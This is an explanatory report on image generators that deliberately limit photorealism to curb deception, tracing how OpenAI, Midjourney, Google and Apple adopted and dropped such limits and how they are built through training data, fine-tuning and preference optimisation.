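# Deliberately limited photorealism as a safety measure in image generators

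## What does it mean to limit photorealism on purpose?

Deliberately limiting photorealism means designing an image generator so that its pictures don't quite look like photographs, to keep people from mistaking invented scenes for real ones. Midjourney did this in 2022 by giving its pictures a distinctive look, and Apple did it from 2024 to 2026 by offering only drawn styles. Other makers have restricted realistic images of real people but left most pictures alone.

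In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, for a photo of a 25-year-old man eating pizza on the grass in a sunny park. One version of their set-up returned a picture that looked like a casual snapshot, which they labelled an "iPhone photo". Given the same request, the 2024 version of Apple's Image Playground app could only have returned a drawing of the man, because the styles on its menu were Animation, Illustration and Sketch, according to AppleInsider.

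### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion and Midjourney are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to a captioned image and a neural network predicts that noise. The network receives the noisy image xₜ, the step number t and the caption, which a text encoder has turned into a list of numbers c. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the prediction as ε_θ(xₜ, t, c). Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average squared difference between this prediction and the true noise ε.

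To make a new picture, the program encodes the user's prompt in the same way and starts from pure noise. It uses the prompt to help predict the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a clear image remains after dozens of these steps. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so people who care about the result usually make several and keep the best.

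Some newer generators are instead autoregressive, meaning they produce an image piece by piece and predict each piece from the ones before it (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes one such model, built into ChatGPT.

Both methods treat a photographic look as one style among many. The training images include captioned photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the model learns which words go with which look. There are several ways to push a model towards or away from a photographic look.

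The easiest way to limit photorealism is through the prompt. Kamali and colleagues first gave Midjourney a plain request for a portrait of Barack Obama, then added "hyperrealistic", then the Oval Office, and then "shot on Kodak" and "grainy". The pictures changed with the wording, while the model stayed the same.

Fine-tuning does change the model. It trains a finished model further on a smaller set of images or preferences, which shifts its output for every later prompt. An adapter, often called a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), gets a similar effect from a small add-on file. Suppose one layer of the model holds a table W of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. An adapter of rank 8 stores two thin tables, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000), and the model runs with W + BA. The adapter therefore stores 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Kamali and colleagues used adapters to add wrinkles and other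 realistic imperfections to their iPhone-style images. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) describes hobbyists who use the same technique to teach a model a particular person's face.

Who can limit photorealism depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it after release, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. A hosted model stays on the company's own computers, so the company can check both the requests users send and the pictures they get back. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a policy check on the request, a second check on all the text and images that enter the generator, and a third on the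 finished picture before the user sees it.

Two such components come up often in the debate over realism. In prompt rewriting, a language model automatically edits the user's request before the image model receives it. An output classifier is a separate model that inspects a finished image and can block it. Because both sit outside the image model, a company can use them to enforce a limit that the weights do not contain. Someone who runs downloaded weights at home can leave both components out.

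### Photorealism as human performance

People usually call a picture "photorealistic" if it looks like a photograph to them. Kamali and colleagues instead measured photorealism by showing people real photographs and generated images one at a time and asking whether each was real or generated. They treated lower accuracy as greater photorealism. If viewers see equal numbers of both and get half of them right, they are doing no better than guessing, and photorealism is complete. The researchers preferred this to asking "Is the image photorealistic?", because the answers would be opinions, and the question can lead people to say what they think the experimenter wants.

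Raw accuracy has a trap in it. A viewer who calls nine pictures in ten fake, whatever they show, will get 90% of the generated images right with no ability at all. The leaning is real: participants in the Kamali experiment started out by calling 63% of images fake, though the habit faded after a few pictures. Researchers therefore often report sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of generated images that the viewer calls generated, F is the share of real photographs that the viewer calls generated, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. For the viewer who calls nine in ten images generated, whether or not they are, H and F are both 0.9, so d′ is zero.

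Defined this way, photorealism depends on the viewer, the scene and the viewing time as well as the generator. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a 30-minute lesson made United States government analysts better at the task. In the Kamali experiment, generated portraits were harder to detect than full-length figures, and participants did worse than chance on 43% of generated images after viewing them for one second but on 17% after twenty seconds.

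The way images are selected matters as much. The Kamali team's hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the unselected images from the same prompts. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found accuracy close to guessing, but on a set of 120 deliberately difficult cases. That result reflects the best images a determined person can choose more than a generator's typical output.

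Whether a generator counts as photorealistic also depends on the date. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls its results a "time-stamped snapshot", since generators improve while viewers pick up new cues. To call a generator photorealistic therefore means that particular viewers, given a certain amount of time in a certain year, failed to distinguish a particular selection of its images from photographs. Any limit on photorealism depends on the same conditions, because a maker can fix how the images look but can't control what the public has learned to recognise.

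### Signatures, caps, defaults and ceilings

Makers have tried two measures, a stylistic signature and a realism cap. A stylistic signature is a visible look, spread over the whole image, that shows that a machine generated it. In its full form, it appears in every output. A realism cap limits how photographic an output may look. Makers can apply it to all images, but they usually apply it only to pictures of real people.

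An image generator can have a realism cap without a signature, or the reverse. A generator that renders every politician as an oil painting stays within a realism cap, but its images have no signature, because human painters make oil paintings too. If a generator instead adds a faint gloss to every picture, an attentive viewer might recognize that a machine made it, but the image could still pass as a photograph on a phone screen. The cap prevents one kind of false belief, that a camera recorded the scene, while a signature has to convey something more specific about where the picture came from.

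Either measure can be a default, which is the look a generator gives unless the user asks for another, or a ceiling, which is the most realistic look it will produce even when asked for more. Image Playground's drawn styles were a ceiling, since the menu held no photographic option. Midjourney's look behaved like a default when Kamali and colleagues worked with it in 2024. They found its stylistic traces hard to eliminate, but camera words in the prompt still made the pictures more photographic. A default changes what casual users circulate without thinking about it, but someone who sets out to deceive will ask for a photograph, and only a ceiling limits what they get.

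Several things besides a deliberate limit can reveal a generated image, and accidental flaws are the most familiar. Kamali and colleagues catalogue extra fingers, slack guitar strings, shadows that point in different directions, and skin with a waxy or plastic sheen. A bad hand is local, so cropping removes it, and a picture without hands doesn't have the flaw at all. A waxy sheen or an odd colour cast is harder to classify, because it can cover the whole image just as a signature does. The difference is the maker's intention. A company keeps a signature from one version to the next but tries to fix a flaw, and once the flaw is fixed, any protection it gave is gone. Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers* describes a comparison of three recent generators whose author expected mangled hands and plastic faces but found the pictures mostly competent.

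A text label, such as a caption reading "AI-generated", usually sits beside the image or in one corner. Labels have a known side effect: when only synthetic pictures carry one, people wrongly conclude that unlabelled pictures are genuine. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) gives this as a reason for Google's different approach. This report calls the side effect the implied authenticity effect, and a visible style could in principle produce it too.

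A hidden watermark is a pattern in the pixels that software can detect but people cannot see. Apple adopted one, Google's SynthID, when it introduced photorealistic output. A hidden watermark does not limit photorealism under the definition above, because viewers without detection software are as likely to be fooled as they would be without the watermark.

### Three awkward pictures

Cult of Mac's *Shocker! Image Playground in iOS 27 is actually useful* compared the old and new versions of Apple's app using prompts that included "A dragon holding a football". If the dragon had flawless scales, natural light and a little lens blur, most people would call the picture photorealistic. It would still score close to zero on the performance test, because everyone knows that nobody has photographed a dragon. The test measures the whole picture, including its subject, while a maker can mostly control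 only the rendering. A signature on all outputs would make the dragon picture somewhat worse for the user and prevent little deception. A cap on photorealism for real people wouldn't affect the dragon, which seems better here, but it would also allow a photographic picture of an invented riot.

A painted portrait of a head of state is recognisable, but no one mistakes it for a photograph. Bariach and colleagues separate likeness from realism by defining a likeness as a depiction that "sufficiently identifies a person" for viewers to wonder whether it represents them. A realism cap would permit the painting, but a ban on likenesses would forbid it. OpenAI has used both kinds of rule. It tried to prevent its DALL·E models from producing any image of a public figure. For GPT-4o, it allowed images of adult public figures, within its other rules, but applied a realism cap to public figures who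 are minors by seeking to block photorealistic images of them.

Such a rule also needs a way to decide what counts as photorealistic, and no company can run an experiment on every picture. OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploaded images into photorealistic adult, photorealistic child and neither. In the company's own test, it caught 99% of the photorealistic people, but about one in ten of the images it flagged as photorealistic people were something else. A classifier like this approximates human judgement, and its results can diverge from that judgement as styles change.

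The hardest case is a real photograph that a phone has processed heavily. Modern phones merge several exposures by algorithm. In 2024 IPTC, a standards body for news metadata, introduced the term "computational capture" to distinguish such pictures from those that AI has generated or edited. That distinction has since become harder to make. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* says that the long-range zoom on its Pro phones uses a diffusion model, the first in its camera app. Android Authority showed how diffusion upscaling can turn one blurred face into eight slightly different people, so a photograph of a real person can contain invented detail.

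This also creates a practical problem for a stylistic signature. If the signature is smooth skin and even lighting, ordinary phone pictures will share it, and viewers will start to reject real photographs. Meanwhile, generated images are becoming more like phone pictures. Johnson (2025), in *Google's AI model is getting really good at spoofing phone photos*, attributed the realism of Google's Nano Banana Pro model largely to its imitation of phone cameras. A usable signature therefore has to be something that cameras do not produce, which rules out most of the subtle options.

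### How a visible limit could prevent deception

Bariach and colleagues observe that most harms from a generated likeness arise when someone distributes the picture, because the person who made it knows that it is artificial. The people a signature has to reach are strangers further along, who never saw the prompt. For it to protect them, five things have to happen in order:

1. The signature is present in the image when it leaves the generator.
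2. It survives cropping, compression, filters and any attempt to remove it.
3. Viewers notice it.
4. They infer correctly that a machine generated the picture.
5. They believe the picture less, or share it less, as a result.

A realism cap relies on much the same sequence, with the inference that no camera recorded the scene.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the losses multiply. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, the whole chain would work about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are only illustrative, but multiplied losses are why even a very recognisable style could have only a modest effect on deception.

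There is reason to doubt that the later steps follow automatically. Kamali and colleagues cite a deepfake study in which participants noticed visual artifacts but rarely connected them with manipulation. A deliberate, well-known style might work better than a stray artifact because people can learn what it means. The link from inference to behaviour looks even weaker. In other research they review, labelling images "potentially misleading" reduced people's stated intention to share misinformation more than labelling them "AI-generated" did. A signature can indicate only that an image is AI-generated, so viewers have to judge for themselves whether it is also misleading.

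## Which companies have limited photorealism, and what became of it?

Since 2021, OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Apple have all limited photorealism in some way. Only Midjourney and Apple limited the look of every picture, and both later dropped the limit. OpenAI and Google mainly limited pictures of people. The companies usually gave deception as their reason, but several of the limits also suited them for other reasons, such as a founder's taste or the need to run the model on a phone.

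### GLIDE: a training set without people

In December 2021, OpenAI researchers described a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters that they didn't want to publish (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, *GLIDE*, 2021). People asked to choose the more photorealistic of two pictures picked the new model's over the original DALL-E's 87% of the time. The researchers warned that releasing the model without safeguards would let people make convincing disinformation and deepfakes with far less skill.

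OpenAI withheld its full GLIDE model and released a weaker one, GLIDE (filtered), whose weights anyone could download. The company gathered several hundred million images from the internet, removed those containing people along with some violent images and hate symbols, and trained a 300-million-parameter network on the rest. Users couldn't switch this safeguard off, as they could a separate filter, because the network had never learned what people look like.

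This restricted the subjects of the pictures but not their style. The small models could often still produce realistic images, but when the team attacked GLIDE (filtered) with adversarial prompts, it never produced a recognisable human. Excluding people is much less precise than capping realism, because it also rules out cartoons of imaginary people.

Using a smaller network also reduced realism. The researchers asked people to compare the large model with a small one trained on the full dataset, including images of people, and converted the answers into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. At its best setting, the large model scored about 105 points higher for photorealism, which corresponds to winning roughly 65% of comparisons.

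The team also looked for ways round the filter. They connected GLIDE (filtered) to CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption and whose training data included images of people. Together they produced some recognisable facial expressions. But CLIP did about as well with an image model that was already public, so GLIDE (filtered) added little to what a forger could already do. The released model could still repaint part of an existing photograph, and the researchers left misuse of this ability for others to study.

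Safety is a convincing explanation here. Keeping the large model private also kept it from competitors, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI removed people from the small one, since it gained nothing commercially from a model that couldn't draw a face.

The limit never formally ended. It simply stopped mattering once people could download other models that do depict humans, such as Stable Diffusion.

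### DALL·E 2 and the rules on faces

OpenAI gave a limited group of trusted users access to DALL·E 2 in April 2022. The model could produce convincing faces, but it ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could regulate users and leave the training data unchanged.

OpenAI asked early users of DALL·E 2 not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces, Jang (2022) wrote for the company in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* on 18 May. She presented this request as part of OpenAI's work on the biases the model had inherited from its training data, and did not mention deception.

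Jang believed the request had been effective in limiting harm. Less than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images were flagged for a possible breach of the content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, or fewer than 15 images in 100,000. But these figures can't show whether the request worked, because they cover every kind of breach and the users were people whom OpenAI had chosen and could expel. A request would probably not work after a public launch, because it relies on users wanting to keep their access.

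Around 21 June, OpenAI emailed testers that they could now share realistic faces of people who don't exist, according to Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*. OpenAI's explanation, reproduced in the forum post *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, said the system would now reject uploaded images containing realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of any public figure. Previously, it had rejected only likenesses of prominent politicians. One forum user asked how the rule would apply to Napoleon, King Tut and the Mona Lisa.

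OpenAI said the two blocks were meant to minimise the risk of deceptive content. In about five weeks, its stated concern about realistic faces had shifted from bias to deception, and it introduced its main remedy for the bias only afterwards. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that made generated people more diverse when the prompt didn't specify race or gender. It also listed the two blocks among the improvements that had given OpenAI the confidence to invite more users. The blocks therefore had a commercial use as well as a protective one, helping OpenAI open the product to people it hadn't vetted.

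The block on uploaded faces lasted three months. On 20 September, Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) reported that OpenAI had lifted it, citing new techniques for detecting and responding to misuse.

OpenAI has kept some version of its restriction on photorealistic images of real people since DALL·E 2. On its product page, *DALL·E 2*, OpenAI said it had used "advanced techniques to prevent photorealistic generations of real individuals' faces". It still promoted the model's photorealism in general, advertising on the same page that evaluators preferred DALL·E 2 to its predecessor for photorealism 88.8% of the time.

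### Midjourney's artistic default

Midjourney took almost the opposite approach that summer. It was a lab of about ten people, and its users typed prompts into shared rooms on Discord, a chat platform where Midjourney's server had roughly a million members. In August 2022, The Verge interviewed its founder, David Holz, for *‘An engine for the imagination’* and asked whether the model could generate realistic faces, given the risk of misinformation.

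Holz said that Midjourney would draw celebrities, but in an artistic default style that was hard to escape. "Maybe if you spend 100 hours trying", he said, you could find a combination of words that looked really realistic. He didn't think the world needed more deepfakes, and later in the interview he said, "We definitely want it to not look like photos." He said Midjourney might make a realistic version at some point, but he wouldn't want it to be the default, and perfect photos made him a little uncomfortable.

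By Holz's account, the look was a very strong default, not a hard limit. 80 Level's *Midjourney Founder Talked about Its Art Style, Copyright & What AI Is* said that Midjourney's images never looked like photos, which was more than he had claimed. The company also had no general rule against likenesses. In the summer of 2022, users could generate painterly images of politicians with Midjourney. DALL·E 2 didn't allow images of politicians at all, but it would produce photorealistic images of strangers.

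Holz also gave a reason of taste in the same interview. If someone asks for a dog, he said, Midjourney could return a photo of a dog, "but that's boring", and the person could find one with an image search. He described the development of the style as "a little ad hoc". The most recent update drew on the pictures that users liked, which is a way to make a product popular but has no obvious connection with deepfakes.

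Holz talked about deepfakes when the interviewer raised misinformation, but he brought up the boring dog himself, in answer to a question about artists, so taste was probably the main reason for limiting photorealism and safety a welcome side effect. A weak model may also have contributed. His remark about the dog implies that Midjourney could have produced photorealistic images if it had wanted to, but outsiders in 2022 could not check whether the 100 hours reflected the company's restraint or the model's limits.

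Some of the traits that made the pictures recognisable were accidental as well. The model favoured blues and oranges, and it kept drawing the same woman's face, which users named "Miss Journey". Nobody at the company knew where she came from. The recurring face would help viewers recognise generated pictures, but Holz called it more of a problem than a feature, and his team was looking for a way to reduce the repetition. Midjourney was therefore already working to remove one of its recognisable traits because customers wanted variety.

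### Version 5 and the Pope's jacket

The rest of the limit lasted about seven months after the interview. Holz had said that a realistic version might come but that he wouldn't want people to get it automatically. Midjourney released version 5 on 15 March 2023. *What is Midjourney?* (Hetzner, 2023) described its look as photorealistic and reported that it was the default by the end of March, although users could switch back to earlier versions.

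Five days after the release, Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, posted pictures of police officers carrying away a handcuffed Donald Trump. He had told his followers that he was making the pictures himself. The following weekend, millions of people saw a Midjourney picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, many of them without any such explanation. Chrissy Teigen, an American model and television presenter, wrote that she had believed the jacket was real and hadn't given it a second thought.

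Her remark shows the kind of deception that a default look could prevent. She wasn't checking the picture for signs of forgery, and had no reason to, since a well-dressed Pope seemed harmless. If the picture had been painterly, she would probably have seen at a glance that it wasn't a photograph. This is one anecdote, and nobody compared the two styles, but the picture was the sort that casual users make for fun.

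Midjourney kept other safety measures after it stopped limiting photorealism. Holz had called the company "the Disney of the space" in January, and its rules still prohibited images that could "inflame, upset, or cause drama". Higgins said that the company had banned him after his pictures spread. But Midjourney was now restricting users instead of limiting how realistic their images looked. A ban comes after a picture has circulated and does nothing for people who have already seen it.

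The commercial appeal of realism was plain within days. ARK Invest, a technology fund manager, argued that version 5 would let people in creative industries design images that had been unimaginable or too expensive. Few of those customers would have wanted a generator whose pictures always looked like Midjourney's. Some of the old look survived, but only as a matter of style.

### Rules about people, 2023 to 2025

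After version 5, the argument about limits was mostly about real people. OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023 and built it into ChatGPT, which gave the company a new place to intervene. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, classifiers checked the user's messages and blocklists caught forbidden terms. ChatGPT also rewrote each prompt, removing the names of public figures among other changes.

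Removing a name from a prompt, unlike refusing the request, still gives the user a picture. The person in it should be a stranger, because the image model never receives the name. The stranger can look as photographic as the model allows, so the rule restricts likeness but not realism. A user may still get a famous person's likeness by describing the face instead of naming the person.

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating people because its pictures of historical figures had been wildly inaccurate, a problem unrelated to photorealism. When Google restored this feature that August with a new image model, Imagen 3, it excluded photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, which are the most likely to mislead people about what a real person said or did. The rule still allows a cartoon of a president or a photorealistic image of someone unidentifiable.

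OpenAI instead moved toward photorealism in March 2025, when it gave GPT-4o the ability to generate images. In its account of the new system, OpenAI listed things that GPT-4o could do better than DALL·E 3, and the first was "It can create photorealistic output". Holz had treated beauty as an alternative to realism, but OpenAI described its pictures as both beautiful and useful, and treated realism as part of what made a generator useful.

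With the same release, OpenAI relaxed its rule on adult public figures, nearly three years after it had extended the DALL·E 2 block to celebrities. It also framed its safety work around "marginal risks", meaning the risks the new system adds. Nichol's team had argued similarly about CLIP in 2021, comparing their model with what the public already had. The trouble with this standard is that it loosens whenever another company releases a realistic generator, because each release lowers the marginal risk of the next one, even if the total amount of deception goes up.

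### Apple's drawn styles

Apple came late to image generation and imposed the strictest limit of the four companies. When it presented Apple Intelligence in 2024, its executives explained why Image Playground would produce only drawings and illustrations. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence keeps AI-generated images playful to avoid deepfake risks* quotes John Giannandrea, who ran machine learning and AI strategy, as saying, "You don't want to make it easy to make deepfakes." Craig Federighi, the head of software engineering, said, "We want to create no confusion on these points."

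Federighi's worry extended to ordinary photographs. Weatherbed (2026), in *Apple is embracing the fantasy of AI photo editing*, recalls that Federighi wanted Apple to "purvey accurate information, not fantasy" and was concerned about whether people would keep treating photographs as evidence of what happened. A drawn style addresses that worry because cartoons, such as the alligator on a surfboard that was one of the pictures Apple had in mind, don't make people trust photographs less.

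Giannandrea hedged his statement in two ways. He said there was no reason to offer photorealism "in the first version", which left Apple free to offer it in a later one. He also pointed out that many other tools could already make photorealistic images, which meant that the limit deprived neither Apple's customers nor a determined forger of much. It could protect people only from pictures that Apple's users would otherwise have made with the app on their phones, though that might still be a lot of pictures, given how many people own an iPhone.

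There are two less flattering explanations, which overlap. iDrop News' *Image Playground Grows Up with Photorealistic AI in iOS 27* accepted that Apple may have wanted to avoid a deepfake controversy, but suggested that its models probably weren't ready for photorealism. The other explanation is hardware. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, was proud that Apple Intelligence ran largely on people's own devices, which is good for privacy but provides far less computing power than a data centre. Small errors are less off-putting in a cartoon than in a photorealistic image of someone you know, so a company with a small model has a good reason to stick to cartoons.

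Apple ended its limit on photorealism when it moved image generation from the phone to its servers, which supports the hardware explanation. On 8 June 2026, Apple (2026) announced that Image Playground could now make images in virtually any style, including photorealistic ones. It attributed this to a new model that runs on Private Cloud Compute, its system of servers for AI requests. Apple developed its new generation of models in collaboration with Google, and it set daily limits on image generation because the server models are so demanding.

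Safety may still have been a real reason. Small models can produce roughly photographic images. Nichol and colleagues got realistic images from a model with 300 million parameters in 2021, though only at 256 by 256 pixels. Apple could have offered a mediocre photographic option in 2024, and it chose not to. But the timing suggests that safety was easy to put first while the alternative was a poor product. Nobody outside Apple can tell whether the company would have held back a good photorealistic model in 2024, because it doesn't seem to have had one.

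### The reversal and the late watermark

Apple, which two years earlier had treated lifelike images as a problem, presented the change purely as an improvement. PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026) quoted Leslie Ikemoto, a director at the company, calling it "a major upgrade for image generation across our platforms". In a video for developers, an engineer on the Image Playground team said that photorealistic images "now look genuinely true to life", according to Apple's transcript.

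In the announcement, Apple promised that every generated image would automatically carry a hidden SynthID watermark, but it did not mention deepfakes. Weatherbed thought the watermark was probably the reason for the reversal. In her view, Apple no longer needed to make generated pictures look unreal because it could now make realistic ones identifiable. She noted that Apple had already marked generated images in their metadata, the information stored alongside the picture, but had used its own system, which no other major platform used as far as she knew.

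Apple released photorealistic image generation before the watermark was ready, though it should have waited if the watermark was what made photorealism acceptable. iOS 27, the iPhone software that brought the new Image Playground, reached the public in mid-September 2026. The watermark came with iOS 27.2, which was released on 26 October according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.2 Features* (2026) and covered the next day in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* (Chawake, 2026). For about six weeks, people could make photorealistic pictures with Apple's app and share them without the hidden mark.

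Apple had given some warning that SynthID would be delayed, at least for edited photographs. MacStories' *Three Features Coming to Photos This Fall via Apple Intelligence* reported from a June interview that SynthID would reach them "later this year". Google opened its SynthID detector to users worldwide on 7 October, but it did not yet work with Apple's models. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, wrote that it would "soon".

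Image Playground is one of five tools that add the watermark from version 27.2 onwards, according to Apple's support page of 5 November, as summarised in KBY Technologies' *iOS 27.2 Invisible AI Watermark in Photos*. An older image gets the mark only if its owner edits it again with one of those tools, so most pictures from the first six weeks will stay unmarked.

The watermark does not do the same job as the earlier limit to a drawn style, which let everyone see immediately that a picture was not a photograph. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) points out that Apple built no watermark reader into its Photos app, so a person has to suspect a picture first and then upload it to Google's detector. Chrissy Teigen, for example, would not have uploaded the picture of the Pope's jacket, because she did not doubt it.

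### What remains in late 2026

None of the four companies now limits realism across all the images its generator makes. Midjourney made its look optional in 2023, Apple includes photographs in its menu, and OpenAI lists photorealism among its product's abilities. Google never set a general limit on the style of its images.

OpenAI now relies mainly on policy checks and on marking its images. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, its 2026 system, it says it checks the request, the material that enters the generator and the finished picture. These checks can block a forbidden image of a real person, but they don't limit how photographic an allowed image looks. Weatherbed and WinFuture both report that OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, so it and Apple now take much the same approach of making realistic pictures with a hidden mark.

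Apple has kept its clearest visual limits in its Photos app, which edits pictures from the camera. *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, an interview with Jon McCormack, describes these limits. The app won't alter the main subject's face, and its Clean Up tool, which removes unwanted objects, won't remove the main subject. The Extend tool, which invents scenery beyond the edge of the frame, can enlarge a picture only once, by 25%, so users can't keep extending a photograph into a scene that never existed.

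These rules, which prevent the app from editing faces, protect the part of a photograph that people are most likely to treat as evidence, namely who was there and what they looked like. But they apply to only one app. Image Playground, another Apple app on the same phone, can show a real person at an event they never attended. In the keynote demonstration that Weatherbed describes, it started from a real photograph of a woman, put a birthday cake in her hands and replaced the whole background. Engadget's *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools* reported that it can also generate pictures of several people from the user's photo library.

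## How is a style or a realism limit built into a generator?

Developers can limit realism inside the model, by changing what it learns, or outside it, by changing users' requests and the resulting pictures. Limits outside the model are easier to adjust, but people who run the model themselves can leave those limits out.

### Training data

The most drastic method is to leave things out of the training set, as OpenAI did with people for GLIDE (filtered). A maker could also leave out photographs, using software to sort billions of images that would be impossible to sort by hand. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes how Krea, a company that makes image generators for creative work, filtered its data. A large vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, labelled some of the images, and Krea trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the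 rest. Krea used such classifiers to remove AI-generated pictures, among other things. The same method would work for photographs.

Removing photographs from the training data limits how realistic a model's images can be, because the model has no photographs to imitate when a user asks for one. The model can still draw, but it loses a huge source of information about what the world looks like. The limit also depends on how well the filter works. If two billion of the training images were photographs and the filter caught 99% of them, 20 million would remain, along with any hyperrealistic paintings and 3D renders.

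Filtering training data can also remove images the maker wanted to keep. DALL·E 2's broad filters removed so many images of women that the model became less likely to generate women. Partly for this reason, OpenAI made the broad filters for DALL·E 3 less strict. It filtered out graphic sexual and violent images and some hate symbols, but not photographs or faces.

To block only named people, a maker could delete the names from the captions and keep the pictures. The model would still learn the faces but wouldn't connect them with anyone. Users could get around the limit by describing the face, the same loophole as in DALL·E 3. Krea does the opposite and adds a known person's identity to the caption, according to AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026), an account of a talk by Krea's Sangwu Lee.

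Lee's talk also suggests a way to build in a default. Krea's captioning software kept leaving out the white walls that paintings hung on. A model trained on those captions may add a white wall when asked for a painting, because it has learned the wall as part of what "painting" means. A maker could create a stylistic signature in the same way, by giving every training image the same look and leaving it out of the captions.

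### Fine-tuning on chosen images and preferences

Fine-tuning starts with a model that can already make photographic pictures and changes how readily it makes them. In the simplest version, the maker continues ordinary training on a small, hand-picked set of images in the style it wants, such as drawings. Krea picked highly aesthetic images and found that, beyond a certain number, their quality mattered far more than their quantity.

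Preference training uses pairs of pictures instead. For each prompt, someone marks one picture as the winner and the other as the loser. A common method is Diffusion-DPO, short for direct preference optimisation, whose objective Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out in full. For one pair, it comes to this:

L = −log σ( −βω [ (E_θ(w) − E_ref(w)) − (E_θ(l) − E_ref(l)) ] )

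- L is the loss, the number that training tries to make small on average.
- w is the winning picture and l the losing one, each with random noise added.
- E is the squared error in predicting that noise, ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖².
- θ marks the model in training, and "ref" marks a frozen copy from before this training began.
- ω is a weight that depends on the step t.
- β comes from a penalty for drifting away from the frozen copy. The higher it is, the smaller the change that satisfies the objective.
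- σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss L is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training lowers the error on the winner by 0.02 and raises the error on the loser by 0.03, so the model gets better at producing pictures like the winner and worse at producing pictures like the loser. The bracket is now −0.05. If βω is 20, the sigmoid's input is 1 and its output is about 0.73, so the loss falls to 0.31.

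The loss would fall by the same amount if the error on the winner rose by 0.02 and the error on the loser rose by 0.07. Lee and colleagues saw both errors rise, which made the model less likely to produce either picture, and fine-grained artifacts appeared late in training. They changed the objective to reduce the problem. A maker that pushes a style too hard in this way may damage the pictures.

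The formula also works for preferences other than beauty. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same kind of objective for safety, and a developer could use it to favor drawings by marking the drawing as preferred to the photograph in every pair. This would only make drawings the default, because the weights would still contain what the model had learned about photographs.

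Such a default can be very hard to override with a prompt. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rewrote 300 ordinary captions to ask for things people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. They tested DanceFlux, a version of the open-weight model FLUX trained heavily for aesthetics. About 64% of the time, its picture for the rewritten caption matched the request no better than its picture for the original caption. But similar training on a different preference score didn't significantly lower the success rate of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Preference training can therefore override explicit instructions, but not reliably enough to serve as a limit.

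### Where the accidental "AI look" came from

Many generators came to share a look that nobody had chosen as a safety measure. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes it as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. Much of this look came from ranking pictures by "aesthetic" scores, first to choose training images and later to choose winners.

The best-known scorer is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that rates how attractive a picture is. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected with it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.2 billion images scored at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 reached 6.5, a threshold researchers often use for fine-tuning. When Taylor's team scored 81,444 artworks, 693 portraits but no abstract paintings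 reached 6.5. The predictor was trained on ratings mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Krea's researchers, quoted in the blog post, found that it favoured women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images.

Even a mild preference adds up when makers apply it repeatedly. Suppose half the portraits in a collection have smooth skin, and smooth portraits are twice as likely to pass each filter. After one filter, two-thirds of the remaining portraits are smooth, and after a second, 80% are.

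Human judges push in the same direction. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank images of faces. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs alone, they still tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality. The researchers then tested five preference models, which predict what people will choose and often provide the reward in later training. For four of them, attractiveness was the facial attribute most closely linked to the score. Generators trained on such scores produced younger and more feminine faces, and sometimes ignored requests for unattractive ones.

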